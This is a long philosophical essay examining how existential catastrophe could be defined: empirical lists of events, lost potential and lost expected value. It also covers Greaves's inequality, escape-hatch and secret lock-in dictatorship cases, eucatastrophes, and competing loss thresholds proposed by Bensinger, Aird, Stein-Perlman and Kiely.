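Torres tentatively suggests that the definition should refer to our current population "or any future population that we care about". That handles both cases, because we would be glad to become *Gedanken experimentus* and would not want the extremist's copies to destroy us. But it makes the definition depend on our values, so two people who care about different successors would have to disagree about which events are existential catastrophes.

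The philosopher William MacAskill raises a similar worry in comments on a paper by Ord. He asks whether "humanity" includes uploaded humans, AI systems that share our goals, or AI systems that do not share them but still produce something valuable. He is not sure there is a principled place to draw the line. He also thinks someone could reasonably believe that if *Homo sapiens* died out, another species capable of advanced technology would have a 90 percent chance of evolving. If one did, it is unclear whether our extinction would count under Greaves's wording, because Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life would have ended only for a while.

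In a note, Greaves allows that whatever replaces us may not need to be sentient. If AI without feelings took over and humans died out, this need not be an existential catastrophe, provided the AI went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives. More fundamentally, she wants the long future to contain many beings whose lives go well. "Intelligent" and "sentient" are factual proxies for this, and they work only as long as intelligent, sentient life and good lives occur together.

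"Premature" is difficult for the same reason. Bostrom uses it to mean before technological maturity, which is a factual criterion. But if humanity reached maturity in 2300 and died out in 2301, its extinction would not be premature in his sense, even though almost all of its possible future would be lost. He could still call it an existential catastrophe, as a case of subsequent ruination, but he accepts that this class rests on a value judgement. Greaves says only that an extinction would not be premature if humanity had lasted as long as the laws of thermodynamics allow. She does not say how much earlier it would have to come to count as premature. Picking a date would make the definition easy to apply, but picking it sensibly would require a view on how much of the future it would be acceptable to lose.

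### A long enough list

Perhaps the definition only needs to be longer. It could list extinction, collapse without recovery, a large fall in the number of people the Earth can support, a world government that nobody can remove, and the loss of human control over the economy. Each item would have its own figures and time limits, and a rule about which successors count.

An observer could apply the list without sharing the values that people had used to choose its items. Similarly, legislators use their values when they set a blood-alcohol limit for drivers, but a police officer can still enforce the limit with a breathalyser.

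A list of observable events would sometimes misclassify an outcome. The world's population might fall to 1 billion because a disaster ruined the soil, or because people wanted small families and enjoyed having more room. Whoever writes the list could add an exception for voluntary decline, but would then have to decide how to treat people who choose small families because their government has spent decades persuading them to. They could keep adding exceptions, and each time they would need to decide whether the outcome was bad enough to stay on the list.

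The list would also include only what its writers had thought of. A list from 1900 would hardly have mentioned engineered pandemics. Kulveit and colleagues warn that gradual disempowerment could cause "types of harm we cannot easily conceptualize or even recognize in advance". When a new kind of case came up, people could not tell from the existing items whether to add it. They would have to ask why they had included the others, and the answer would presumably be that each would ruin the future.

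A complete list of existential catastrophes still seems to exist in principle. It would include every possible history of the world, with all the facts about it, and mark the ones that contain an existential catastrophe. If two histories cannot differ in value without also differing in some fact, the marked histories define existential catastrophe without value words. But no one could write this list, and marking it correctly would require already knowing which histories were catastrophic. A person with different values would mark different ones.

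### What is impossible about an empirical definition

Linch Zhang reportedly called an entirely empirical definition of existential risk "kind of impossible." This is too strong if it means that nobody can state such a definition, but it could be true that nobody can state one that picks out the right cases.

None of the six difficulties shows that an empirical definition is impossible, though the problems with permanence and the lack of survivors come closest. If "empirical" meant that people living at the time could always check, neither permanent collapse nor extinction would qualify. But that standard is very demanding. It would also exclude a claim about which day of the week the last dinosaur died.

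The other four difficulties support, to different degrees, the claim that no empirical definition picks out the right cases. Catastrophes that people survive defeat the extinction definition, but not every definition that lists other events as well. The argument about harm outside the event rules out definitions that rely only on deaths or damage at the time, and gradual disempowerment rules out those that require a distinct event. A definition that described long-lasting conditions instead could avoid all three problems. The problem of who counts as humanity is harder to avoid, because it arises even for extinction, and each repair depends on a judgement about which futures would be bad. So an empirical definition might match one person's verdicts on every case that person has considered, but writing it and revising it for new cases would require that person's values.

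## Defining existential catastrophe by lost potential or lost expected value

If people need their values to decide what belongs on a list of catastrophes, they could put those values into the definition itself. Greaves does this by defining an existential catastrophe as any event about as bad as premature human extinction, or worse, whether or not humanity dies out.

The benchmark is useful only if extinction would be enormously bad, which Greaves assumes for simplicity. People who disagree would need a different benchmark. For example, someone who thinks extinction would be no great loss because humans harm so many animals could set that harm aside and use only the value of the human lives that extinction would prevent.

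We could measure how bad an event is by what actually follows from it, by what it rules out, or by how it changes the probabilities of better and worse futures.

### Value lost in fact

Greaves begins with an ex post definition (3.1), which says that an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She measures that value as the amount the world would lose if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. This leaves out anything that does not depend on us, such as the pleasures of aliens who never have contact with humans, but it includes what humans do to other animals.

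It also means nobody has to decide where zero is on the scale of value. Suppose the future is worth 100 with humanity in it and 0 without. If distant aliens add 1,000 units in both cases, the figures become 1,100 and 1,000, but the value of humanity's future is still 100.

Greaves calls Definition 3.1 reasonable, though it differs from those already in the literature. Her road-crossing case suggests why other writers have avoided it, since it counts helping the pedestrian as an existential catastrophe if a permanent dictatorship happens to follow. Greaves considers a stricter reading of "brings about", on which the loss would still have to follow if the starting conditions had been slightly different. A war that kills everyone meets this condition, but the road crossing does not, because a moment's delay at the kerb would have led to different births and a different history. The stricter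 reading already brings in probabilities, so she thinks it may be more natural to use expected value from the start.

### Potential as the best future still open

Most writers on existential risk define it in terms of lost potential, as Bostrom and Ord do in the definitions that Greaves numbers 5.1 and 5.2. They therefore need a way to measure potential.

Humanity's potential cannot simply be the whole range of futures open to us. Maheshwari points out in *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, a review of Ord's book, that this range includes futures full of genocide and mass suffering, so on this definition extinction would be bad partly because it deprived us of those futures. She thinks this is easy to fix by including only good futures, whatever one takes "good" to mean.

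Greaves considers a measure from a note to Ord's book that avoids the problem. It defines humanity's potential as the value of the best future that remains possible. On this measure, potential can fall but never rise, since a future that has become impossible presumably cannot become possible again. She compares a loss of potential to staying home from a party where you would have met the love of your life. If that relationship is now impossible, your best possible future has become worse.

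One problem with defining existential catastrophe by lost potential is that hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after human extinction, there is a tiny chance that a quantum fluctuation would recreate everyone, atom for atom. So if potential means the best possible future, not even extinction destroys it. We could count only realistic possibilities, but a realistic possibility is presumably one with a high enough probability, and this definition was supposed to avoid using probabilities.

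Greaves's other objection rests on a case she calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A totalitarian regime takes over the world and is very likely to last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1 percent chance that people will overthrow it. The best future still open to humanity is as good as it was before the takeover, so on this measure humanity has lost no potential and the takeover is not an existential catastrophe.

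That is hard to accept, and Ord evidently does not intend it. In a passage quoted in the Convergence Analysis essay, he says an existential catastrophe can leave "some remote chance of recovery".

Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already used a similar case, Example B, against Bostrom's definition. A totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth, and there is only a slight chance that humanity will ever escape. They think this should count as an existential catastrophe, because we have the same reasons to prevent it as to prevent other existential catastrophes. But they also find it odd to call it one if humanity later escapes, since the loss of potential was not permanent. They conclude that humanity's potential is not all or nothing.

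### Potential if humanity does its best

Ord's note also mentions that humanity's potential could be measured as the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. This is close to the ordinary sense of a student's potential, which is what she could achieve if she worked hard and chose well.

Greaves rejects this measure because many of the scenarios that worry people are bad because humanity would not act well in them. A world dictatorship could end tomorrow if the dictators decided to free everyone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a flourishing future is worth 200 and a ruined one 0. Under the dictatorship, humanity has a 1 percent chance of flourishing given how people will actually behave, but a 90 percent chance if everyone, including the dictators, behaves as well as possible. By this measure, humanity's potential is still 0.9 × 200 =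 180, so the takeover has reduced it only slightly.

One could try to fix the measure by considering only what the regime's subjects could achieve at their best. Their chances might well be close to 1 percent. But the definition would then need a rule about whose good behaviour to assume, and a rule that works for every catastrophe seems hard to write. Maheshwari has a more basic doubt about treating humanity as a single agent. She writes that humanity is fragmented and disorganised, and currently has no procedure for making decisions as a group.

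Measuring potential by assuming the best conduct still has an advantage. It preserves the Convergence Analysis essay's distinction between destroying humanity's potential and keeping it but never using it well. Expected value blurs this distinction, because a future in which people will almost certainly waste every opportunity has about the same expected value as one in which they have no opportunities. Greaves does not discuss the distinction. She concludes that potential, on the best understanding of the word, is equivalent to expected value, and that referring to expected value directly would be less confusing.

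### The loss of expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord reached the same view through Example B. Their definition (iii), the loss of a large fraction of expected value, does not require deciding whether potential has been lost. Greaves adds "of the future of humanity" to this definition, for the reason discussed earlier with the aliens, and numbers the result 4.1. She uses expected value because it is standard in decision theory, but says that people who prefer another way of valuing uncertain prospects can use that instead.

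She then writes the definition as an inequality. Leaving out the labels for whose probabilities they are and when, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α(E[V, p] − E[V, p_X]).

The symbols mean the following:

- V is a value function, which gives each possible history of the world a number for how good it is.
- p is a set of probabilities for those histories, before taking account of C.
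- E[V, p] is the expected value of the future, given those values and probabilities.
- p_C is what the probabilities become on the supposition that C happens.
- X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and p_X is what the probabilities become on the supposition that X happens.
- α (alpha) is a number below 1 that stands for "a large fraction". How large it should be is a separate question, and the examples below use 0.9.

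The left side is therefore the expected value that C destroys. The bracket on the right is the expected value that immediate extinction would destroy, so the inequality holds if C destroys more than a fraction α of that amount.

The escape hatch shows how this works. The numbers are again only illustrative. Before the takeover, humanity has an even chance of a future worth 200 or one worth 0, and extinction is also worth 0. The expected value is

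0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 0 = 100.

After the takeover, the chance of the good future is 1 percent:

0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 0 = 2.

The takeover has destroyed 98 of the 100 units. This is more than 0.9 × 100 = 90, so it is an existential catastrophe, although the best possible future is still worth 200.

| | Best future still possible | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Before the takeover | 200 | 100 |
| After the takeover | 200 | 2 |
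| After the hatch closes | 0 | 0 |

The inequality gives the wrong result if the future is likely to be worse than extinction. If the regime is so cruel that a future under it is worth −50, the expected value after the takeover is 0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × (−50) = −47.5. The right side of the inequality is then 0.9 × (−47.5 − 0), or about −43. An event that changes nothing, such as a game of chess, destroys 0 units. Because 0 is greater than −43, the inequality counts every game of chess played under the regime as an existential catastrophe. Greaves warns that the benchmark works only if extinction would be enormously bad. That may be true today but false after a bad enough takeover, so people living under such a regime would need a different definition.

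Another worry is that losing a very valuable but unlikely future can count as an existential catastrophe. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a future worth 10,000 and a 99 percent chance of one worth 1. The unlikely future contributes 100 of the roughly 101 units of expected value. An event that rules it out is then an existential catastrophe, even though that future would probably never have come about and most people might not notice the difference. In the online discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's paper, one commenter was not sure that such an event should be called an existential catastrophe. The reply was that Bostrom has this kind of case in mind. Humanity may have only a small chance of settling the galaxy, but much of the future's possible value depends on it. Anyone unconvinced by that reply may be objecting to expected value in general, and could make the substitution that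 Greaves allows.

### When the hatch closes

Now suppose the regime finds and fixes the weakness that might have brought it down. The expected value falls from 2 to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say this is a second existential catastrophe, because humanity loses most of the expected value that was left. This also satisfies the inequality, since 2 is greater than 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

This seems right for people living under the regime. The 1 percent chance is all they have, and they have the same kind of reason to protect it as we have to prevent the takeover.

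It seems less natural from our point of view. The takeover destroys 98 units and the closing of the hatch destroys 2, so someone today who could prevent only one of them should care 49 times as much about the takeover. A historian who recorded "two existential catastrophes" would give a misleading idea of when the damage was done. A definition based on fractions would even count a war that ruined humanity's last century before the universe became uninhabitable, although humanity would already have had nearly all of its possible future.

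It is probably worth accepting that a second existential catastrophe can follow the first. Otherwise, every loss would have to be measured against what humanity had at some fixed date, and people born into a damaged world could not call the dangers they face existential. But this means existential catastrophes can differ enormously in size, so we cannot tell how much humanity has lost from the number of catastrophes alone.

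### Finding out that a catastrophe has happened

One commenter on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's paper raised the problem that bad news could count as an existential catastrophe. Suppose astronomers discover a comet that will almost certainly destroy the Earth unless people stop it. People who expected a long future now expect a short one. If expected value depends on what people know, the discovery has destroyed most of it, so the discovery itself is an existential catastrophe. Another commenter concluded that we should then keep expected value high by not looking into existential risks.

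A co-author of the paper replied that they had specified objective probabilities to avoid this. The comet was on its way whether or not anyone had seen it, so its discovery did not change the objective probabilities.

Greaves shows how to deal with the problem without objective probabilities of that kind, by using evidential probabilities, which are how likely the evaluator's evidence makes each possible future. She avoids relying on people's actual beliefs because a bad day might make someone much gloomier about humanity's prospects, and that should not count as a catastrophe.

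Greaves defines a catastrophe by holding the evidence fixed at one time and working out what the evidential probabilities become if we suppose the event happens. She does not define it as an event after which these probabilities get worse, because they also change as people learn things. She uses a case called "Secret lock-in" to compare two ways of supposing the event, conditioning (her Definition 4.2) and counterfactual imaging (4.3).

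A dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for nearly everyone. People organise a resistance and reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. In fact, powerful AI technology has made the regime permanent, but only its inner circle knows this. D is the event in which everyone else finds out. It seems that the catastrophe was the takeover, and that D is only people's discovery that the regime is permanent.

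An example with invented numbers shows how the two methods differ. Suppose the future is worth 100 if people can still overthrow the regime, and 0 if the regime is locked in or humanity is extinct. Before the discovery, people's evidence gives lock-in a probability of 10 percent, so the expected value is 0.9 × 100 = 90. This is equivalent to 100,000 equally likely worlds, 10,000 of them with lock-in. People find convincing evidence of lock-in in 891 of those 10,000 worlds. They find equally convincing but false evidence in 9 of the other 90,000.

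Conditioning on D leaves the 900 worlds where people make the discovery. In 891 of them, or 99 percent, the regime is locked in. The expected value is therefore 0.01 × 100 = 1, a loss of 89. This is more than 0.9 × 90 = 81, so D is an existential catastrophe.

Imaging on D means keeping all 100,000 worlds and considering what each one without the discovery would have been like if people had made it. Finding evidence of lock-in does not cause lock-in, so the 10,000 worlds with lock-in still have it and the other 90,000 still do not, although people in them now have misleading evidence. The probability of lock-in is still 10 percent and the expected value is still 90, so D destroys no value and is not a catastrophe.

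Imaging counts only what the event would bring about. It leaves out what Greaves calls backtracking counterfactuals, which reason from an effect back to its cause. The objection that the regime would have to be locked in if people discovered the lock-in relies on such a counterfactual.

Philosophers developed this distinction partly to deal with Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor offers you a closed box and an open one containing a thousand dollars. The predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take just that box. Taking just the closed box is good evidence that the million is there, but doesn't cause it to be there. Conditioning therefore favours taking one box, while imaging favours taking both.

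Greaves does not think that conditioning leads to bad decisions in Secret lock-in, because people cannot make D less likely without also making good news about the regime less likely. With the invented numbers, the expected value rises from 90 to about 90.8 if people investigate and do not find evidence of lock-in. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible results average exactly 90, so people gain nothing by refusing to look. The worry about avoiding research on existential risks therefore seems mistaken even if one conditions. Still, Greaves prefers to say that D is evidence of a catastrophe without being one, which is what imaging implies.

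Even with imaging, the takeover may not count as an existential catastrophe. Suppose that the expected value beforehand was 100, and that people's evidence gave any such takeover a 10 percent chance of being permanent. Relative to that evidence, the takeover reduced the expected value only to 90, so it was not an existential catastrophe, even though the regime was in fact permanent. To get the intended answer, one has to describe the event as a takeover by a regime that is locked in. With evidential probabilities, then, whether an event counts can depend on how much its description includes.

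### Chances that do not depend on anyone's evidence

Objective chances would give a more straightforward answer. Once the regime has the technology to stay in power, the chance of overthrowing it drops almost to zero, regardless of what anyone knows. In Definition 4.4, Greaves compares the expected value of humanity's future at two times, using the objective chances at each. An existential catastrophe occurs between them if the expected value falls by more than a fraction α of its initial level. In Secret lock-in, the fall happens when the regime locks itself in. The later discovery makes no difference, because the chance of recovery was already almost zero.

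This definition also suits catastrophes without a decisive event, such as the gradual loss of human influence. The two times being compared could be fifty years apart. The comparison would show that a catastrophe had happened in between, but not which of the many things that happened in that period caused it.

Greaves suggests taking these chances from ordinary large-scale descriptions of the world. They cannot be the chances in fundamental physics, because if physics is deterministic, the actual future has always had a probability of 1, so the expected value never changes and there are no existential catastrophes. People say that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads, and they need not take this back if they learn that physics is deterministic. Similarly, President Kennedy could put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even.

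In the discussion of their paper, the author who defended objective probabilities offered a similar compromise, which was to imagine an outside observer who is "well-informed but not perfectly informed". The author also suggested taking something like an average of many hypothetical observers' subjective probabilities, but a critic could not see how averaging subjective opinions would produce anything objective.

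Greaves's version has a related problem, because there are many large-scale descriptions, including those of biology, psychology and the social sciences. A political scientist who studies how dictatorships fall might give the regime a 5 percent chance of collapse, while an engineer who studies its surveillance system might give it almost none. Greaves thinks that one level of description could be the right one, or that an event could be an existential catastrophe at one level and not at another, but that either answer would need more development. She is inclined to stay with evidential probabilities, because choosing a level makes the alternative unhelpfully complicated.

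### Catastrophes in the past

Evidential probabilities also have a drawback. Suppose a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010, everyone has known it since, and someone asks in 2023 whether the takeover was an existential catastrophe. The evidence in 2023 already includes the takeover, so supposing that it happened changes none of the probabilities. The left side of the inequality is therefore zero, and the takeover appears not to have been an existential catastrophe, even though it was the worst event in history.

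The obvious reply is to use the evidence that people had before the takeover. Greaves suggests that "was it an existential catastrophe?" may mean "was it one when it happened?", and the answer to that can be yes. She also notes a similar puzzle in the philosophy of science, the problem of old evidence. On one popular account, evidence supports a theory by making it more probable. Astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein showed that general relativity explained it. Since they were already certain of the oddity, it seems unable to have made the theory more probable, yet everyone agrees that it supported the theory. Greaves expects that whatever solves this puzzle will also solve the one about old catastrophes.

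This does not seem a serious problem for people who want to prevent future catastrophes. Readers more troubled by it have a reason to prefer objective chances, which Greaves acknowledges. The chances in 2009 and 2011 do not depend on when someone asks about them.

### What "permanent" adds

Greaves prefers a definition that uses evidential probabilities and counterfactual imaging, and she adds the condition that the loss of expected value be permanent. This condition is meant to exclude a case she calls "Short-lived astronomical suffering", in which a sadist's victims all live this century.

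In one sense, the sadist's victims are a permanent loss too. Suppose the expected value of everything from the 2020s onward was 100 and the torment reduced it to 5. It will always be true that the sadist destroyed 95 percent of that value. To exclude this case, Greaves considers the future from each later date onward. The future from 2200 onward is as good as it would have been without the sadist, so the loss is not permanent in this second sense.

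If "permanent" means that humanity never in fact recovers, the trouble with Example B returns, because a takeover with an escape hatch will turn out not to have been an existential catastrophe if people escape. Cotton-Barratt and Ord introduced expected value partly to avoid this problem. The solution is to judge permanence by probabilities as well. At the time of the takeover, the expected value of the future from 2200 onward, or from any later date, is far lower than it would otherwise have been, despite the 1 percent chance of escape. On this reading, the takeover meets the condition and the sadist's crime does not.

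Greaves mentions that people could add further conditions to the definition, such as that the catastrophe must result from badly managed new technology. Each addition makes the definition more informative about the cases people worry about, but also longer and less widely applicable.

### Existential eucatastrophe

If the regime with the escape hatch falls, the expected value in the example rises from 2 to 200. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event like this an "existential eucatastrophe", adapting J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. Their definition (iv) is an event that causes expected value to be much higher after it than before. They call the chance of such an event an "existential hope".

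This makes Example B somewhat less odd. The takeover was an existential catastrophe, and it still counts as one after the escape, which was an existential eucatastrophe. The same could be true of a real disaster. In the discussion of the paper, one commenter proposed the Toba eruption as a past existential catastrophe, on the view that only about 1,000 breeding pairs of humans survived it. Another doubted that it had destroyed most of the expected value, but conceded the point after a third considered the prospects before the outcome was known. If extinction was very likely at the time, which is much disputed, the eruption was an existential catastrophe even though humanity recovered.

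Cotton-Barratt and Ord's example of a eucatastrophe is the origin of life, which may have greatly increased the expected value of the planet's future. Greaves adds the industrial revolution and says future examples might include the settlement of space and friendly advanced AI.

Greaves uses a simple model to show when preventing catastrophes and promoting eucatastrophes are the same activity. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that the future is worth 200 if some great success S happens, 10 if it doesn't, and 0 if humanity goes extinct. If S has a 50% chance of happening, the expected value is 105. Learning whether S will happen then raises or lowers the expected value by 95. Success is therefore a eucatastrophe and failure is a catastrophe, so making S more likely both increases existential hope and reduces existential risk.

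But if S already has a probability of 99 percent, the expected value is about 198. Success then adds only 2 units, while failure takes away 188, so failure is still a catastrophe but success is only what everyone expected. The two activities also differ if a failure is not an event. Founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet would be an event, but never founding one would not be. Cotton-Barratt and Ord make a similar point about a planet where life could have arisen but did not. They find it clearer to say that the planet missed a eucatastrophe than that it had a catastrophe lasting billions of years.

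### The value function and the probabilities

To apply any of the expected-value definitions, a person needs a value function, and it has to do more than rank possible futures. In the escape-hatch example, a future under the regime was worth 0, no better than extinction. Suppose someone else thinks that life under the regime would be dull and unfree but still fairly good, and values that future at 95. After the takeover, the expected value is 0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 95, or about 96. The takeover has then destroyed only 4 of the 100 units and is not an existential catastrophe. Both people could rank freedom above the regime, and they could agree on every fact about how the regime treats its subjects. They disagree about how much worse the regime is, and there is no instrument that could measure this. (Whose values the definition should use in such a case is a further question.)

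Applying the inequality also requires probabilities, both for what happens after the event and for how well the future was likely to go anyway. This is because it compares the loss with the expected value of humanity's future before the event. The Convergence Analysis essay quotes Ord as saying that if our potential greatly exceeds the present state of civilisation, then locking in that state would be an existential catastrophe. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child, who does not suffer immediately but may lose most of what life could have offered.

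On an expected-value definition, whether Ord is right depends on how hopeful one was about the future before the lock-in. Suppose the best future is worth 200, the present state locked in forever is worth 5, and the only other possibility is extinction, worth 0. An optimist who gives the best future an even chance starts from an expected value of 100, so the lock-in destroys 95 percent of it. A pessimist who gives it a 3 percent chance starts from 6, so the lock-in destroys only 1 unit out of 6, and the pessimist has to deny that it is an existential catastrophe. Some people take such a bleak view seriously. The essay *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* notes that, on some assumptions, premature extinction is already likely enough to make the expected value of the future low.

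More evidence would presumably bring the optimist and the pessimist closer together, but they would still have to judge which probabilities it supports. Greaves thinks there is a fact about what the evidence supports, even if it is hard to work out. She also allows that more than one set of probabilities may be a reasonable response to the same evidence. In that case, an event could be an existential catastrophe under one reasonable set of probabilities but not under another.

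## How large a loss must be, and whether to draw a line at all

An expected-value definition needs a threshold for how large a loss must be. Cotton-Barratt and Ord write only "a large fraction". Greaves, who calls this fraction α in her inequality, suggests 90 percent but says 50 percent would also be reasonable. She accepts that the choice is somewhat arbitrary because she thinks the concept of existential catastrophe is vague or arbitrary in the same way.

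Ord's remark that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains" combines two standards. If an event destroyed 60 percent of humanity's potential, the greater part would be gone, but the remaining 40 percent would not be very little. Aird uses the stricter standard, requiring the loss of "the vast majority". In the thread that Linch Zhang started, he doubted that people's estimates of the risk would change much if the bar were 99 percent instead of 75.

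Aird is right if nearly all the outcomes people fear would destroy more than 99 percent of humanity's potential. Extinction would, and so would a permanent tyranny hardly better than extinction. However, a civilisation that permanently wasted four-fifths of its potential would count as an existential catastrophe with a threshold of 75 percent but not 99 percent. Whether the threshold matters therefore depends on how likely such intermediate losses are.

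### Ten percent or ninety

Zhang and Aird had discussed this with Rob Bensinger, who had surveyed AI safety researchers about existential risk. In one question, he asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". Zhang was unsure how to read "drastically". If it meant a large proportion, a future 99.9 percent as good as it could have been would not count. If it meant a large absolute amount, such a future might count, because the missing 0.1 percent could be astronomical.

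Bensinger had meant a large proportion. Distant galaxies are receding from us, so he estimated that each day of delay in settling the universe puts hundreds of thousands of stars out of reach. In absolute terms, almost anything people do today could therefore have enormous consequences. He thought the concept of existential risk was useful because it directs attention to whatever threatens a large fraction of the future's value.

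When Zhang asked what fraction of the future's possible value must be lost for an existential catastrophe, Bensinger said that 10 percent was enough. He would consider a future with the other 90 percent a win, since humanity would have got past some of the risks that now seem greatest, but it would still contain an existential catastrophe. He thought a loss of 0.1 percent would be very bad but not quite an existential catastrophe.

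Zhang could not find either figure in Bostrom's definition, where "drastically curtail" read more like poetry than a boundary. But he did find a passage that implies a lower limit. Bostrom had argued that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth delaying the settlement of space by more than 10 million years, because galaxies last for billions of years. He contrasted existential risk with the delays that people could realistically affect, which he put at years or decades. Zhang generously allowed a full century. If a delay of 10 million years costs 1 percent of the future's value, a delay of 100 years costs

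(100 / 10,000,000) × 1% = 10^-7,

or one part in ten million. A loss of that size is presumably not an existential catastrophe. This does rule something out, but it is a million times smaller than Bensinger's 10 percent, so it gives very little help in choosing between the serious proposals.

Aird thought Bensinger's reading was unusual. He guessed that most people would take Bostrom's and Ord's words to mean that 10 percent or less of the value remains, whereas Bensinger required only that 10 percent be lost. Aird would call most of the losses in between "non-existential trajectory changes", meaning lasting changes in how well the future goes that fall short of an existential catastrophe. He did not think the label made them less important, and he thought it was an open question which kinds of loss people should work hardest to prevent.

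Bensinger defended his lower figure by comparing lost value with death tolls. He could see why someone would distinguish a disaster that kills 90 percent of people from one that kills 40 percent, because extinction or permanent collapse seems much more likely to follow the larger one. But he saw no similar jump between losing 90 percent of the future's value and losing 40 percent. In his experience, it was more often useful to distinguish a 40 percent loss from a 0.4 percent loss.

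He also suggested two reasons for the stricter usage. "Existential" sounds like a threat to humanity's existence, which implies an outcome about as bad as extinction. Also, someone who thinks very few things would cause middling losses might reserve the term for near-total ones, so that listeners appreciate how bad those would be. After checking Bostrom's later paper, Bensinger accepted that its four classes make sense as a complete list only if every existential catastrophe leaves at most a small fraction of the achievable value. He still found his own definition more useful, though he wondered whether to call a loss of 5 percent or more a "hyperastronomical catastrophe" instead.

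Aird seems to read Bostrom and Ord correctly. Bensinger's argument has some force on the separate question of which line would be useful, but it also counts against his own proposal, because if nothing special happens when the loss reaches 90 percent, it is hard to see why anything special would happen at 10 percent.

### A fraction of what?

People can agree on a percentage and still disagree about what it is a percentage of. Bensinger compares the future with what it could have been. Greaves compares it with what people previously had reason to expect, which can give a very different answer.

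In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) estimates that humanity has a better than 80 percent chance of getting through this century without a near-total loss of value. But he expects the future, if humanity does get through, to be less than 10 percent as good as the best it could feasibly achieve. If we treat these figures as exactly 80 and 10 percent, and count a near-total loss as 0, the expected value of the future is 0.8 × 10 percent, or 8 percent of the value of the best feasible future.

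Now suppose some event locks in a future worth 5 percent of the best. The loss is 95 percent when measured against the best, which makes the event an existential catastrophe under every rule so far. But if we measure against the expected 8 percent, the loss is only 37.5 percent, so the event is not an existential catastrophe on either of Greaves's figures.

Bensinger would call a locked-in future 60 percent as good as the best possible one an existential catastrophe, because 40 percent of the value has been lost. But that future would be more than seven times as good as people had reason to expect, and on Greaves's account the event that secured it would be an existential eucatastrophe.

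The choice of baseline also affects how many futures count as existential catastrophes. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse call a future "mostly-great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one, which they define as a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If the threshold is half of that value, any lasting future that is not mostly-great counts as an existential catastrophe. On MacAskill's estimates, that would include most of the futures in which humanity survives, even some that are wonderful by present standards.

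### A fall of one standard deviation

Stein-Perlman did not think a precise definition was worth having, but he suggested that one could require expectations to fall by at least about a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the possible values are spread around their average. He wanted to avoid defining the loss as a fraction, because then, once one catastrophe has destroyed nearly everything, losing the little that remains would count as another.

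His suggestion solves that problem. Suppose again that humanity has an even chance of a future worth 200 or one worth 0, so the expected value and the standard deviation are both 100. A dictatorship takes over and leaves only a 1 percent chance of the good future. The expected value is now 2 and the standard deviation about 20. If the regime then removes the last chance of escape, the expected value falls by 2, which is only a tenth of a standard deviation, so this does not count as a second catastrophe.

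The takeover does not count either, because it lowers the expected value by 98, just short of the 100 required. Extinction lowers it by exactly 100 and barely qualifies. Even extinction would not qualify if the good future had been less likely to begin with. With a 10 percent chance of a future worth 1,000, the expected value is still 100 but the standard deviation is 300, so extinction lowers the expected value by only a third of a standard deviation. When the alternatives are one good future and nothing, extinction meets this standard only if the good future had at least a 50 percent chance.

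If Stein-Perlman meant the obvious spread, then the worse humanity's prospects are, the harder it would be for anything to count as an existential catastrophe, including the end of humanity. He did not specify which spread he had in mind, so a different choice might avoid this result.

### Kiely's absolute bar

All these rules are relative, so they can count a loss as a catastrophe even if the future that remains is almost unimaginably good. In Linch's thread, Kiely said that this "just feels wrong". He proposed an absolute bar instead, under which no existential catastrophe has happened if the world can still reach a certain level of value, however much better things might have been.

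He measured value in "utilons", an invented unit. One utilon is the average value, per person, of the conscious experiences of the billion happiest people on Earth during 2020. He set the threshold at 10^30 utilons, a rough and admittedly arbitrary mark of where a future begins to seem "astronomically good".

Suppose the best possible future is worth 10^40 utilons. The table shows which locked-in futures would count as existential catastrophes if the threshold were Kiely's bar or a loss of 10, 50 or 90 percent of that value.

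| Locked-in future | Share of the optimum | 10% loss | 50% loss | 90% loss | Below 10^30 utilons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 × 10^39 utilons | 95% | No | No | No | No |
| 6 × 10^39 utilons | 60% | Yes | No | No | No |
| 5 × 10^38 utilons | 5% | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 10^31 utilons | One billionth | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 10^29 utilons | One hundred-billionth | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The future worth 5 percent of the optimum supports Kiely's position, since it is worth 500 million times the minimum he sets. In one of his examples, an AI fills the universe with "amazing conscious minds" but uses its resources far less efficiently than it could. People who heard that an existential catastrophe lay ahead would be unlikely to picture such a future.

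A commenter on an earlier version of the proposal replied that if this verdict feels wrong, that may be a reason to doubt the ethical theory that values futures this way. If the numbers are right, locking in the 5 percent future loses 95 percent of the optimum, while extinction would lose only the other 5 percent if humanity was otherwise going to get that future. The lock-in would therefore be 19 times as great a loss, and a term meant to convey what is at stake ought to cover it. Someone who cannot believe that should probably change the numbers rather than the threshold.

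### Whether a happy Earth is good enough

Kiely's bar of 10^30 utilons is much higher than it looks. If ten billion people lived on Earth at a time for a billion years, all as happy as the happiest billion people in 2020, that would make 10^10 × 10^9 = 10^19 happy years, or 10^19 utilons. This is only one hundred-billionth of the bar. Bostrom has used a rough figure of ten billion people per star. At that density, humanity would have to settle about a hundred billion stars, roughly a galaxy's worth, for a billion years to reach the bar.

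Kiely might accept this result. He lists a future in which "we never leave the solar system" among the disappointing futures that an existential catastrophe could lock in. But he proposed the bar because it seemed wrong to say that an extremely good future had included an existential catastrophe, and a billion years of peace and happiness on Earth would seem extremely good to most people.

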